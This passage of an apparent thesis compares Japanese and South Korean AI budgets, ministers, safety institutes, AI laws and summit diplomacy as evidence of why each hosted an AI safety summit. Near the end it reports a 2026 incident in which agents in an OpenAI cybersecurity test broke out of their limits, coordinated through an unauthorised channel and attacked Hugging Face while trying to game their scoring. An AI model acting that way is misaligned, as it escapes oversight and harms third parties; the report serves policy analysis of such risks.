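| 2027 (proposal) | A separate 4.7tn won | A national AI model and other frontier AI projects | Not found |

MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) reports the 9.9 trillion won for 2026 and describes it as nearly triple the year before. The original proposal was slightly larger, at about 10 trillion won, which MLex's *South Korea's 2026 budget sets 206 percent rise in funding* reports as a 206% increase. That is 3.06 times the 2025 figure, which was therefore about 3.3 trillion won (10 / 3.06). According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Budget Set at 10 Trillion Won for 2026*, critics complained that the budget lacked detailed plans and questioned the feasibility of projects that had skipped the usual preliminary reviews.

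For 2027 the government grouped its spending differently. *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026) reports 21.3 trillion won for three "megaprojects": semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI, which is AI that operates robots, vehicles and other machines. This is 97.2% more than in 2026, so the same items must have received about 10.8 trillion won that year (21.3 / 1.972). Comparing the 21.3 trillion with the older 9.9 trillion would overstate the rise as 115%.

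Not all of the 21.3 trillion won is AI spending. It includes money for expanding chip production, which Korea would want to support even without AI. The government also plans to provide power, water and industrial land for the three megaprojects. Money Today (2026) reports 5.8 trillion won of research and development for them, an increase of only 18.5%. If that sum is part of the 21.3 trillion, research accounts for less than a tenth of the increase. Money Today also reports 4.1 trillion won for AI within a separate list of ten strategic technologies, up 69.1%. Korea's AI promotion is growing by 18.5%, 69.1% or 97.2%, depending on which official total is used.

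President Lee repeated the 21.3 trillion won figure to the National Assembly on 2 November 2026 and asked members to pass the budget by 2 December. Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, describes another 4.7 trillion won as separate from that sum. If the two sums do not overlap, they total 26.0 trillion won. The 4.7 trillion won is for "frontier AI" projects, including a Korean model that Lee wants to perform as well as any in the world. "Frontier" here refers to building such a model, and nothing in the description suggests the money is for testing its dangers.

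The figure most important to the thesis is missing. A search found neither the Korean institute's budget nor its headcount, though both may be public. Without them, nobody can calculate the share of Korea's spending that went to safety, but we can estimate what it would be if Korea spent as much on safety as a country known for taking frontier risk seriously.

Britain gave its institute an initial budget of £100m, which Japan's Cabinet Office converts to about ¥20bn. This is about 177 billion won at the exchange rates that the Cabinet Office and Stan use.

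| Denominator for 2027 | Share if Korea spent 177bn won on its institute |
|---|---|
| AI among the ten strategic technologies, 4.1tn won | 4.3% |
| The national model and frontier AI projects, 4.7tn won | 3.8% |
| Research for the three megaprojects, 5.8tn won | 3.1% |
| The three megaprojects, 21.3tn won | 0.8% |
| The megaprojects and frontier AI projects together, 26.0tn won | 0.7% |

Even if the Korean government matched Britain's whole starting budget in a single year, that spending would equal less than 1% of the 21.3 trillion won megaproject total. So the contrast between that total and a small safety institute cannot by itself show that Korea lacks conviction.

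### The British institute as a yardstick

Comparing the institutes directly avoids the denominator problem. Japan's Cabinet Office made such a comparison in April 2026 when it argued for a stronger institute.

| | Japan | Britain | United States | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including people with other posts | More than 200, of whom 90 are specialists; target 300 | About 30 in 2024; target 80 | Not found |
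| Money | ¥0.38bn (2024) and ¥8.8bn (2025), both supplementary | About ¥20bn at the start; period not stated | About ¥1.5bn for 2024 | Not found |

Annual spending is the best basis for comparison, but the Cabinet Office gives only the British institute's initial budget, not how long it was meant to last. If it covered two years, Britain was spending about ¥10bn a year, and if it covered four, about ¥5bn. Japan's ¥0.38bn for 2024 was then between 4% and 8% of the British level, and its ¥8.8bn for 2025 was between about 90% and 175%.

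The British figures have probably changed since then. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) reports that a plan published in October expands the British institute's funding. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that the same plan gives four security programmes £415m of the £621m that the government itemised. That is 67%, far above any share in Japan's tables. However, the figure comes from one announcement about selected programmes, and calculating Japan's share from a sheet about its safety institute would produce an equally high one.

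Japan's staffing is less impressive than its latest budget. Its institute had about a seventh as many people as Britain's in April 2026, and some of them worked there only part-time. The ¥8.8bn comes to more than ¥280m for each of its 31 people, which so small a staff could hardly spend by itself, and much of the money will go to others. Under METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a plan for part of the work, funds pass from the Cabinet Office through METI and the institute's parent agency to private contractors. This may be a quick way to obtain test tools, but it builds less expertise inside the government than hiring would.

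The Cabinet Office found that after two lean years, Japan's institute lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. The institute had not looked for hidden backdoors in AI systems or tested whether someone could deliberately make them malfunction. Because it was short of staff and money, it had ended up writing guides for companies. METI also described the institute's staffing and budget as weak from the start.

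These officials were asking for more money, so they had a reason to make the institute sound weak. They also describe its resources as overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts, although their own table gives the American institute about 30 people. But their account is specific, and it embarrasses the government that published it. For two years, Japan was telling other countries how to govern advanced AI while its own safety institute could not properly test an advanced model. A government that wanted an institute mainly for its international reputation could have accepted that.

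A larger British AI budget may explain part of the difference. A chart in *AISIへの期待*, by Saito (2026), a Cabinet Office official, puts government AI spending from 2019 to 2023 at $26bn in Britain and $10bn each in Japan and Korea. But the regular AI budgets reported to Japan's AI Strategy Council for those five years add up to about ¥564bn, which is less than $4bn at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses. Supplementary budgets may account for some of the gap, but governments and analysts clearly count AI spending in different ways, so the chart's figures are uncertain.

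### Does a small share show weak conviction?

The first premise of the budget argument is plausible only if "substantial" means enough to do the job. Testing a model takes skilled people, access to the model and some computing power. Building a rival model takes far more computing power, and a data centre needs land, electricity and many thousands of expensive chips. Korea plans to supply 10,000 of these chips for its national model alone. A government could be deeply worried about frontier risk and still spend a hundred times as much on promotion as on safety. Even if Japan had matched Britain's ¥20bn in one year, that would have been about 2% of the money available for AI in 2026.

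The level of spending is therefore a better test than the share. Japan did badly on this test in 2024 but much better with the 2025 supplementary budget, if the institute can use the money well.

Governments may also pay for safety under other headings, such as cybersecurity and defence, but Japan's military spending makes the imbalance look worse. The government's AI total already includes defence research, and in 2026 the ¥6.8bn for unmanned combat vehicles was about six times the whole regular governance budget. Japan's defence ministry lists AI first among nine priorities in its budget request for 2027. The main AI projects in the request are a decision-support system for the joint command, a platform called an "AI orchestrator", a secure cloud and stronger communications. These would help the armed forces use AI, and none is described as a way to test frontier models for severe risks.

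Japan's spending on AI safety is probably somewhat higher than the budget label suggests, though there is no evidence of a large hidden programme. Some of it may fall under cybersecurity. The Cabinet Office's table for 2026 mentions new research on cyber defence but gives no amount, because officials could not separate the AI part. The 2025 supplementary budget also includes some safety work under "building AI", where the communications ministry has a project to create a platform for evaluating AI systems.

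Jun reports a Korean budget of 38.3 trillion won for public safety and economic security in 2027. The items Jun names include nuclear-powered submarines, disaster prevention and the supply of key materials, but not AI safety. This is weak evidence that the budget contains no AI safety funding, because a newspaper summary of a budget this large could easily omit a small institute.

### The summit year as the baseline

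Japan's supplementary funding for the institute rose 23-fold in one year, from ¥0.38bn to ¥8.8bn, while its supplementary spending on AI as a whole rose 2.6-fold. Asia News Network reported in December 2025 that the government intended to double the institute's staff. Under the Cabinet Office's roadmap, the institute would have 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set a longer-term target of 200, explicitly to match Britain.

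A fair test of whether either country has retreated on safety starts from the year it hosted, 2023 for Japan and 2024 for Korea. Japan's safety spending has risen since 2023. Japan had no safety institute for most of that fiscal year, and even the budget request that followed the Hiroshima summit included almost nothing for testing models. Promotion spending has grown by hundreds of billions of yen, but that growth doesn't show that Japan has retreated on safety.

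The increase is weaker evidence of why Japan hosted. Both supplementary budgets came after Kishida had left office, and powerful models had become much better at hacking by then. The Cabinet Office's April plan cites a September 2025 case in which a Chinese state-backed group used Anthropic's Claude to carry out most of a cyberattack. New evidence of danger could have persuaded even a government that had not been particularly worried in 2023 to spend more.

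The stated reasons for the money also mix standing and commercial aims with safety. The Cabinet Office wanted a stronger institute so that Japan could lead international rule-making, and gave it the purpose of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. METI measures the success of its part of the work by higher private investment in AI. But the Cabinet Office also gave the institute the job of preventing AI incidents that threaten people's lives or national security.

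It is still unclear whether the higher funding will last, because a supplementary budget is a one-time source and researchers' salaries recur every year. In December 2025 a committee of the ruling party asked for stable annual grants, and four months later the Cabinet Office was still considering how to provide them. After Takaichi ordered in July 2026 that the institute be strengthened, the Cabinet Office requested ¥100.9bn in the 2027 budget for AI designed for particular industries and public services. The request includes safety and risk evaluation of high-performance AI but gives no separate figure for it. If that work received a tenth of the money, its share would exceed the ¥8.8bn.

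In Korea, the totals for AI promotion in 2023 and 2024 are missing, as is the safety institute's budget, so there is no baseline for comparison. The known figures do show that the large increase in promotion spending came after the change of president. The last budget drawn up under Yoon gave AI projects about 3.3 trillion won, and the first under Lee gave them 9.9 trillion. If the institute's budget was the same in both years, its share of AI spending fell by two thirds without anyone cutting its funding. To show that Korea had retreated from safety, a critic would need to find that the institute itself had lost money or staff since 2025, its first full year.

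## Which ministers ran AI policy and what they were told to do

Budgets can lag a leader's intentions by a year or more, so it is useful to also check what leaders ordered their ministers to do. In Japan, several ministries shared responsibility for AI when Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and they still do.

| Office | Minister at the Hiroshima summit | Minister in late 2026 | Main AI tasks in 2026 |
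|---|---|---|---|
| Communications ministry | Takeaki Matsumoto, a former foreign minister | Hisayuki Fujii, a former civil servant | Hiroshima Friends Group, disinformation |
| Economy ministry (METI) | Yasutoshi Nishimura, a former trade official | Ryosei Akazawa, who led the 2025 tariff talks with Washington | Physical AI, chips, helping firms adopt AI |
| Foreign ministry | Yoshimasa Hayashi, a former defence minister | Toshimitsu Motegi, in his second spell in the post | Helping the AI industry expand abroad, talks on military AI |
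| Digital Agency | Taro Kono, a former foreign and defence minister | Toshiharu Furukawa, a doctor and lawyer | AI in government |
| Cabinet Office | Sanae Takaichi, for science and technology | Furukawa again, for AI strategy | The AI law, the safety institute, an AI summit |

The ministries' tasks come mostly from the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which names a lead ministry for most measures. The Cabinet Office leads on the safety institute and the review of the AI law, but also on investment in AI for particular industries, so the same officials promote AI and are responsible for its safety.

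Takaichi has dealt with AI for longer than anyone else in the table. As communications minister in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, she chaired the Takamatsu meeting at which Japan proposed that humans should be able to keep control of AI systems. Despite this experience, the orders she has given since becoming prime minister in October 2025 are poor evidence of why Kishida acted.

### The AI Strategy Headquarters and the 2026 reshuffle

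In 2023 Kishida relied on the AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts. The AI law of 2025 created an AI Strategy Headquarters, with the prime minister in charge and the whole cabinet as members.

The body does little debating. According to the minutes of its third meeting, on 19 December 2025, twelve ministers and a vice-minister made statements and Takaichi gave seven instructions, all in ten minutes. The digital minister, who also handled cybersecurity, mentioned attacks that use AI, and the minister responsible for the police mentioned malware written with AI. No minister mentioned mass-casualty weapons or loss of control. Akazawa talked about data, robots and making Japan the country with the highest rate of AI use. He did not mention the safety institute, although it belongs to an agency under his ministry.

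Takaichi then told him to strengthen it. In her second instruction, she ordered Akazawa and Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, to bring in people from industry, universities and every ministry. She set the target of 200 staff in the same instruction, citing growing public anxiety about AI safety.

Onoda, a former junior defence minister, covered AI as one of several subjects. In the reshuffle of 17 September 2026, the AI job passed to Furukawa, who also received science, space, oceans, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the entertainment industry. Takaichi told the press that the reason was that nobody could discuss digital reform of government without AI. She gave Akazawa an additional post for spreading AI through industries short of workers, such as care, transport and construction. Her opening remarks did not mention the safety institute.

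A month later the cabinet created another body, the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council. 日本時事新聞's *政府、AI・デジタル改革推進会議を設置* (2026), an article on a small Japanese news site, lists thirteen ministerial seats held by eight ministers, none of them the foreign or defence minister. Under the cabinet's decision, the council's job is to change regulations, build infrastructure and get AI into use, with minimising the risks of AI as a premise.

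The chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, set its timetable on 22 October. He wanted three subjects completed first, by the end of the year: a picture of an AI-driven Japan in 2030, principles for reforming rules, and faster adoption. "Strengthening AI governance" would come after New Year. That order fits a government that puts promoting AI first. However, Kihara also told Furukawa to press on with the AI law and the safety institute, and the review of the law was already under way separately.

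### Who controls the safety institute

In December 2023, Kishida gave the order that led to Japan's safety institute. The institute is within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to METI and the Digital Agency. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. These details come from the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応*, a set of slides from early 2026.

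Thirteen government bodies are connected with the institute, including the police, the defence ministry and the National Security Secretariat. The institute also has agreements with national laboratories, some of which have considerable expertise in AI safety. But the Cabinet Office concedes that the institute has not been able to direct the laboratories' work and only uses their results. For example, a national laboratory produced a dataset for making Japanese-language output safer, which the institute then offered to other countries under its own name.

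Kishida left the safety testers in an agency under the industry ministry (METI), so he may not have expected safety and industry to conflict. In mid-2025, METI's representative told a government meeting that AI policy needed both "innovation" and "discipline", and placed the safety institute under discipline alongside a checklist for AI contracts, according to minutes from the Cabinet Office of Japan.

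The ruling party wanted to reduce METI's control. On 19 December 2025, the same day as Takaichi's seven instructions, a party committee proposed an institute that developers around the world would engage to test frontier models before release. It wanted the Cabinet Office to share control of the institute and every ministry to send staff. In early 2026 the Cabinet Office was exploring the change in the law that this would require. Sharing control would give the institute a second government body to protect it, but hardly an independent one, since the Cabinet Office also promotes AI.

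Takaichi herself has pursued both AI safety and investment. When she met Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in October 2025, Anthropic and the institute signed an agreement to share information on testing models. She thanked Amodei for this cooperation and, in the same remarks, asked for further investment in Japan.

### Takaichi's instructions of 10 July 2026

The July instructions are the best single piece of evidence of what Takaichi wants, because they cover AI promotion, safety and diplomacy together. She gave them at the fifth meeting of the AI Strategy Headquarters, as it approved the draft second basic plan. According to the prime minister's office, she began by saying that high-performance AI would help solve Japan's problems and strengthen the nation, but also brought new risks, such as misuse in cyberattacks.

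The table sorts her instructions by the motive each one fits. "Vertical AI" is the government's term for AI built for a single industry or public service.

| Instruction | Minister named | Standing | Promotion | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in vertical AI | Onoda | Weak fit | Strong fit | Weak fit, through cyber defence |
| Build and spread physical AI | Akazawa | Some fit | Strong fit | No fit |
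| Rewrite regulations for a world with AI | None | No fit | Strong fit | No fit |
| Review the AI law so that government can evaluate high-performance AI | None | Weak fit | Some fit | Strong fit |
| Strengthen the safety institute | None | Some fit | Some fit | Strong fit |
| Hold an AI summit in Japan soon | Onoda | Strong fit | Strong fit | Weak fit |

Takaichi wanted government and companies to invest together in vertical AI for three groups of fields: those that make Japan more competitive, those that relieve labour shortages, and strategic ones such as defence and cybersecurity. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026) reported that the strategy presented that day covered 19 fields, including drug development and police work. Better cyber defence would reduce one frontier risk, but most of the plan is industrial policy.

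Akazawa's orders on physical AI were to create a Japanese development base, support research and mass production of robots, and set up a world hub for AI robotics. The hub might bring some prestige. Takaichi herself met companies in the field on 12 November and told her growth minister to put their requests into a plan due by the end of the year, according to 日本時事新聞.

She also ordered a thorough rethink of regulations that ministries had written without AI in mind. This could include new protections, but the basic plan links it mainly to AI adoption.

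The stated purpose of the AI law review is the text's clearest sign of real concern about frontier risk, because evaluating a powerful model does not by itself help sell robots. Ordering a review takes little effort, but by November a Cabinet Office working group had also drafted legal duties for providers of high-performance AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). The newspaper's follow-up a week later said the duties were aimed at models that could help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty terrorism.

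The basic plan says Japan's safety institute should evaluate frontier models in advance to help prevent threats to national security, and collect reports of AI incidents from other countries. A government interested only in appearances could have stopped at publishing guides. But the plan also treats trustworthiness as Japan's competitive edge, so a capable institute would also help sell Japanese AI.

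In one speech, Takaichi named a minister for vertical AI, physical AI and the summit, but for the law and the institute she said only that "we" would proceed. She had named two ministers for the institute in December, and Kihara named Furukawa in October, so the speech alone is weak evidence that nobody was responsible for safety.

Overall, the instructions support the thesis's third premise for 2026, since promotion came first and took up most of the text. They count against extending the second premise to Takaichi, because she tied the law and the institute to evaluating powerful models more plainly than Kishida ever did in his 2023 and 2024 speeches. According to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), she named cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers at a meeting hosted by France on 9 November. However, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Premierministerin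 fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit* that she did not sign the final document.

### Why Japan wants an AI summit

The Cabinet Office is unusually candid in its slides about the purpose of a summit. The slides begin by describing AI as a technology that determines national power and citing the rivalry between the United States and China. Officials argue that chairing an AI summit, showing leadership and making Japan's presence felt are "extremely important" if Japan is to become the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

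They expected three benefits:

- a stronger Japanese presence, which would help Japan spread the Hiroshima process and lead talks on trustworthy AI
- companies, skilled people and investment from abroad, especially for physical AI, vertical AI and AI for science
- greater public interest in AI, leading more people to use it

The summit's stated aims do not include preventing a severe accident or attack. Officials wanted to host it before they had settled the topics, budget, host city or guests. This is some of the strongest evidence in the Japanese record that standing was a motive, though it also fits commercial gain. However, an AI summit has a broad subject by definition, and hosts often settle the agenda late. "Trustworthy AI" also had some substance by then, since the government was paying to expand the safety institute.

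Of the eleven governments compared in the slides, only Japan never sent a minister or leader in person to the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris summits. It sent parliamentary vice-ministers, the most junior political rank in a Japanese ministry, to all three. Kishida joined Bletchley online and sent his video message to Seoul, and ministers may have had duties in parliament. Even so, Japan's attendance fits neither motive well, because a government seeking standing would normally send its leader, and one that feared frontier AI would want someone senior there. Japan again sent a parliamentary vice-minister to the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs ONISHI's attendance at the Global Dialogue* (2026).

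Officials may have noticed the problem, since they put the comparison in a presentation that argued for hosting. If so, Japan wants to host partly to regain standing it has lost since the Hiroshima summit. At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, Takaichi was still reminding other leaders that Japan had led the international discussion (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"*, 2026).

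The slides give 2028 or later as the target for Japan's summit, because Switzerland had already claimed 2027. In February the Swiss president said that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). So when Takaichi told Onoda in July to arrange an early summit, the next free place in the series was 2029, unless Japan could share a turn or hold a separate event. Takaichi repeated the aim of an early summit in November.

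Her government has since adopted the goal of making Japan the leading AI nation after the United States and China, and it plans to declare this in its revised security documents, as *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) reported in late November. Korea wants the same rank, which it calls AI G3. But this goal is about technological strength, while the thesis is about standing among the countries that write the rules. A government can want to be strong in AI without caring much about that standing.

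### Korea's ministries under Yoon

South Korea's science ministry handled most of the government's work on both AI promotion and AI safety. Lee Jong-ho, the minister at the time of both the Bletchley and Seoul summits, was a semiconductor engineer and a professor at Seoul National University, which may help explain why he raised the subject of low-power chips at a safety summit. Yoo Sang-im, who succeeded him in August 2024, was a materials scientist from the same university.

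In its Digital Strategy of September 2022, the ministry promised that Korea would play "a central role in shaping international AI norms from 2023", according to Ramage, in *Timeline of the South Korean Government's AI Efforts*. The lead ministry therefore planned to seek standing, or at least influence, more than a year before Britain offered Korea a summit. In October 2023, a week before Bletchley, it announced plans to consider watermarks for AI-generated content and to support voluntary checks of AI reliability. These were safety measures, but neither dealt with frontier risk.

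Other ministries had narrower jobs. The foreign ministry ran the AI Global Forum. The industry ministry set up a committee on industrial uses of AI on 8 May 2024, two weeks before the summit, and the defence ministry had opened an AI centre in April. Park Sang-wook, an academic specialist in science policy, handled AI in the presidential office as senior secretary for science and technology.

Yoon gave his clearest instructions four months after the summit, when he launched the Presidential Committee on AI, which he chaired. According to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, it had thirty private members, ten ministers, the science secretary and a deputy head of the National Security Office. The vice chairman was a university president. A professor from the technical university KAIST led the subcommittee on safety and trust. The other four subcommittees covered technology,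 industry, law, and talent and infrastructure.

At the first meeting, Yoon announced a "national all-out effort" to reach the top three. He promised a national computing centre and said he would reform copyright and privacy rules so that they protected core values without obstructing innovation. He again named fake news and deepfakes as the dangers. He listed the Seoul summit among his achievements.

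### Lee Jae-myung's appointments and priorities

Lee became president in June 2025 and created a separate post of senior secretary for AI in the presidential office. The first, Ha Jung-woo, came from Naver, where he had worked on the company's AI models and led a centre that dealt with AI safety. Lee's first science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had run LG's AI research institute, which builds its own large models. That October the government raised the science minister to the rank of deputy prime minister. Lee also turned Yoon's committee into a National AI Strategy Committee, which he chairs.

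Lee's first appointees knew how to build frontier-scale models, whereas Yoon's had mostly come from universities. The backgrounds of Lee's appointees suggest that he wanted a Korean model industry, but not that they were ignorant of the risks. Ha's work at Naver is a reason to think that at least one person near the president understood those risks.

The nearest Korean counterpart to Takaichi's July instructions is Lee's budget address to the National Assembly on 2 November 2026. The match is imperfect because a president asking lawmakers for money will naturally focus on what the money buys.

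| Korean priority | Standing | Promotion | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon, September 2024: reach the top three | Strong fit | Strong fit | No fit |
| Yoon: build a national computing centre | Weak fit | Strong fit | No fit |
| Yoon: reform rules that obstruct innovation | No fit | Strong fit | No fit |
| Yoon: create a subcommittee on safety and trust | Some fit | Some fit | Some fit |
| Lee, November 2026: fund chips, data centres and physical AI | Weak fit | Strong fit | No fit |
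| Lee: build a Korean model as good as any in the world | Strong fit | Strong fit | No fit |

Both presidents put promotion first, and Yoon's list was written close enough to the summit to support the third premise for Korea. Lee's priorities are consistent with continuing that policy on a much larger scale. They are weaker evidence of how concerned he is about frontier risk, because an order to strengthen the safety institute would more likely appear in the science ministry's annual work plan than in a budget speech. Japan's stronger evidence of conviction may be partly due to this difference between the two texts.

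### Do industry ministers reveal anything?

A defender of either government could object that economic and technology ministries run AI policy almost everywhere. The Cabinet Office's comparison of summit delegates shows that Canada sent its industry minister, Italy its enterprise minister and India its electronics minister. Britain, which started the summit series because of frontier risk, keeps its safety institute in a ministry for science, innovation and technology. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department.

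So the ministry's name is almost useless as evidence of a government's priorities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of governments that put promotion first give AI to such a ministry, and 90% of governments that fear frontier AI do the same. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. An observer who started with a 50% probability that a government puts promotion first would move to 51% after learning that it chose such a ministry.

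The objection does not apply to what ministers were told to do, whether they could overrule colleagues, or whether a leader repeatedly raised one subject. The British and Japanese institutes both belonged to economic ministries, yet for two years only the British one could properly test a frontier model.

Neither Japan nor South Korea had a minister during its summit whose main job was to reduce frontier risk, and neither is known to have appointed one since. Furukawa comes closest. He is responsible for the AI law, the safety institute and cybersecurity, but he also co-chairs the council for spreading AI, so he would represent both sides in a conflict between caution and adoption. Takaichi would have to settle it, and she has not specified in her instructions which should take priority.

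## Which binding limits on frontier AI each government accepted or declined

Binding limits are the hardest test of a government's conviction about frontier risk, because a legal duty lasts until parliament repeals it, while a minister's instructions can lapse at the next reshuffle. Seven months after the Seoul summit, South Korea passed a law that put a duty on the developers of the largest models. Japan passed its own AI law five months later, without any such duty.

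### Japan's AI law of May 2025

Japan's parliament passed the Act on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies on 28 May 2025, under Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba. The law has no computing threshold, no separate category for frontier models and no penalties. Under Article 7, its main provision on companies, firms that use AI in their business must cooperate with the government's AI measures and should try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries.

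Under Article 16, the government must study cases in which improper development or use of AI has damaged people's rights and interests, and it can then give guidance to the firms involved. A firm that ignores the guidance faces no fine. The law's basic principles list crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as dangers. All three were on the AI Strategy Council's 2023 list, and neither list includes loss of control.

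Japan relies mainly on the Hiroshima code for advanced developers. Companies can publish their own answers to a questionnaire about how they follow it. Nineteen organisations did so in the first round in April 2025, and 31 had answered a revised version by October 2026, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. Seven were Japanese both times. The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare, but no government can punish a company for a bad answer or for not answering.

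In February 2024, members of Japan's ruling party outlined a stricter law that would have required developers of advanced models to test them for dangerous abilities and report to the government, with penalties for those who refused. It never became a bill. By the time parliament acted, the government's expert advisers had recommended regulating only where voluntary efforts would not be enough.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required American developers to report their safety tests. The sketch had followed American commitments closely, and Japan dropped its requirements around the time the United States did. Japan may have done so out of loyalty to an ally, or because its government had never much wanted the requirements.

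The 2025 law therefore supports the thesis's second premise for Japan only weakly, because Ishiba's government could have worried about frontier models and still doubted that a Japanese law would change what American and Chinese developers built. In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group drafted duties that would address that doubt, but they were not yet law.

### Korea's AI Basic Act

Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes out of 264, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the act is meant to promote AI, including through support for data centres, research and adoption. It also gives the AI safety institute a legal basis, which makes the institute somewhat harder to close.

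Article 32, the part that matters most for frontier risk, applies to AI systems whose training used more computation than a threshold set by presidential decree. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to train a model. It adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and rights. The European Union's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models is 10²⁵, a tenth of Korea's. Biden's 2023 order used the same figure as Korea's decree, so Korea may have partly borrowed this too.

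The penalties are small. The largest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and only three failures can lead to one:

- not telling users that they are dealing with AI
- not appointing a representative in Korea, which large foreign firms must do
- disobeying an order from the science ministry to stop or correct a breach

The ministry can fine a developer that neglects Article 32 only if the developer refuses to comply with an order issued after an investigation. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year on fines, so the first one could not come before late January 2027.

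| | Japan's law, May 2025 | Korea's AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of the largest models | None specific to them; all firms must cooperate with government measures | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry |
| Computing threshold | None | 10²⁶ operations, with further conditions |
| Testing by outsiders before release | Not required | Not required |
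| Largest fine | None | 30 million won |
| Grace period | Not needed | At least one year for fines |

On paper, Article 32 goes further than Korea needed to go if it only wanted to be first. The science ministry advertised the act as the world's first comprehensive AI law to take full effect, but it could have made the same claim about a law that only required labels on AI-generated images.

It is less clear whose conviction the article reflects. Yoon had co-chaired the Seoul summit, but the Assembly impeached him, suspending him from office, twelve days before it passed the act. Both his science ministry and the opposition, which held the majority, had wanted a law. Lee's government then wrote the decree and granted the grace period. The near-unanimous vote is better evidence of what Korean politicians in general would accept than of why Yoon agreed to host.

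### Whether any model crosses Korea's threshold

When the act took effect, the science ministry's position was that no model, Korean or foreign, yet met the conditions for Article 32. The government therefore gave up little by adopting the duty in that article.

The computing threshold alone was within reach, however. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the Korean threshold, to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Developers rarely publish such numbers, so outside estimates can be far off, but several American models released in 2026 very likely passed 10²⁶ as well. If the ministry still thinks Article 32 covers nobody, it must be relying on the other conditions or on different estimates. It is not known to have applied the article to any model since.

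Korean developers are further from the line, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the 10,000 chips that the government plans to supply for its national model each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a training run of that length would use

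4 × 10¹⁸ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is less than a third of the threshold. At this speed the run would have to last more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. Chips twice as fast would halve the time, so a long run on newer hardware could cross the line, but an ordinary one would not.

The threshold therefore exempts most of Korea's own industry for now, so Article 32 requires little sacrifice at home. Any serious difficulty would come from Washington, if Korea applied the article to American companies.

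A run of 10²⁶ operations on H100 chips would take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That is roughly seven thousand times the largest fine, $20,000. No developer would change a frontier model to avoid that fine, but a company might still comply to stay on good terms with the ministry or because its customers expect it to.

Korea accepted a binding limit, which Japan had not done by December 2026. This is modest evidence that Korea was concerned about frontier risk. Much stronger evidence would be if, after the grace period ends, the science ministry ordered a large American developer to fix something.

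### The Call for Control

Japan and South Korea had a chance to support stricter limits in September 2026, when Norway and Finland published a joint appeal during the United Nations General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and its first supporters.

The appeal followed incidents that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was using in an internal cybersecurity test broke out of their limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research later found that about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message channel and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents were mostly trying to work out how the test would score them.

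The leaders asked companies for safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed levels of ability.

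Leaders or ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed the first version of the statement. Japan and South Korea did not, and neither had joined by 24 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted Japan among the "biggest AI powers" that had not signed, with the United States, China, Britain, France and India. France joined the next day. By 25 September, Perspektif counted 26 countries and noted that Britain, Italy and Poland were still missing. The statement remained open to new signatories, but neither Japan nor South Korea is known to have joined later or explained why it stayed out.

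Signing the Call would not have legally bound either country. Even its request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, and it doesn't specify who would enforce it. But a prime minister who had signed would look inconsistent if the government then refused to require testing at home. This would have put real but limited pressure on Japan, which had no testing requirement. The pressure on Korea would have been smaller because developers above its threshold already had a legal duty to assess risks, although Article 32 doesn't require outside testing before release.

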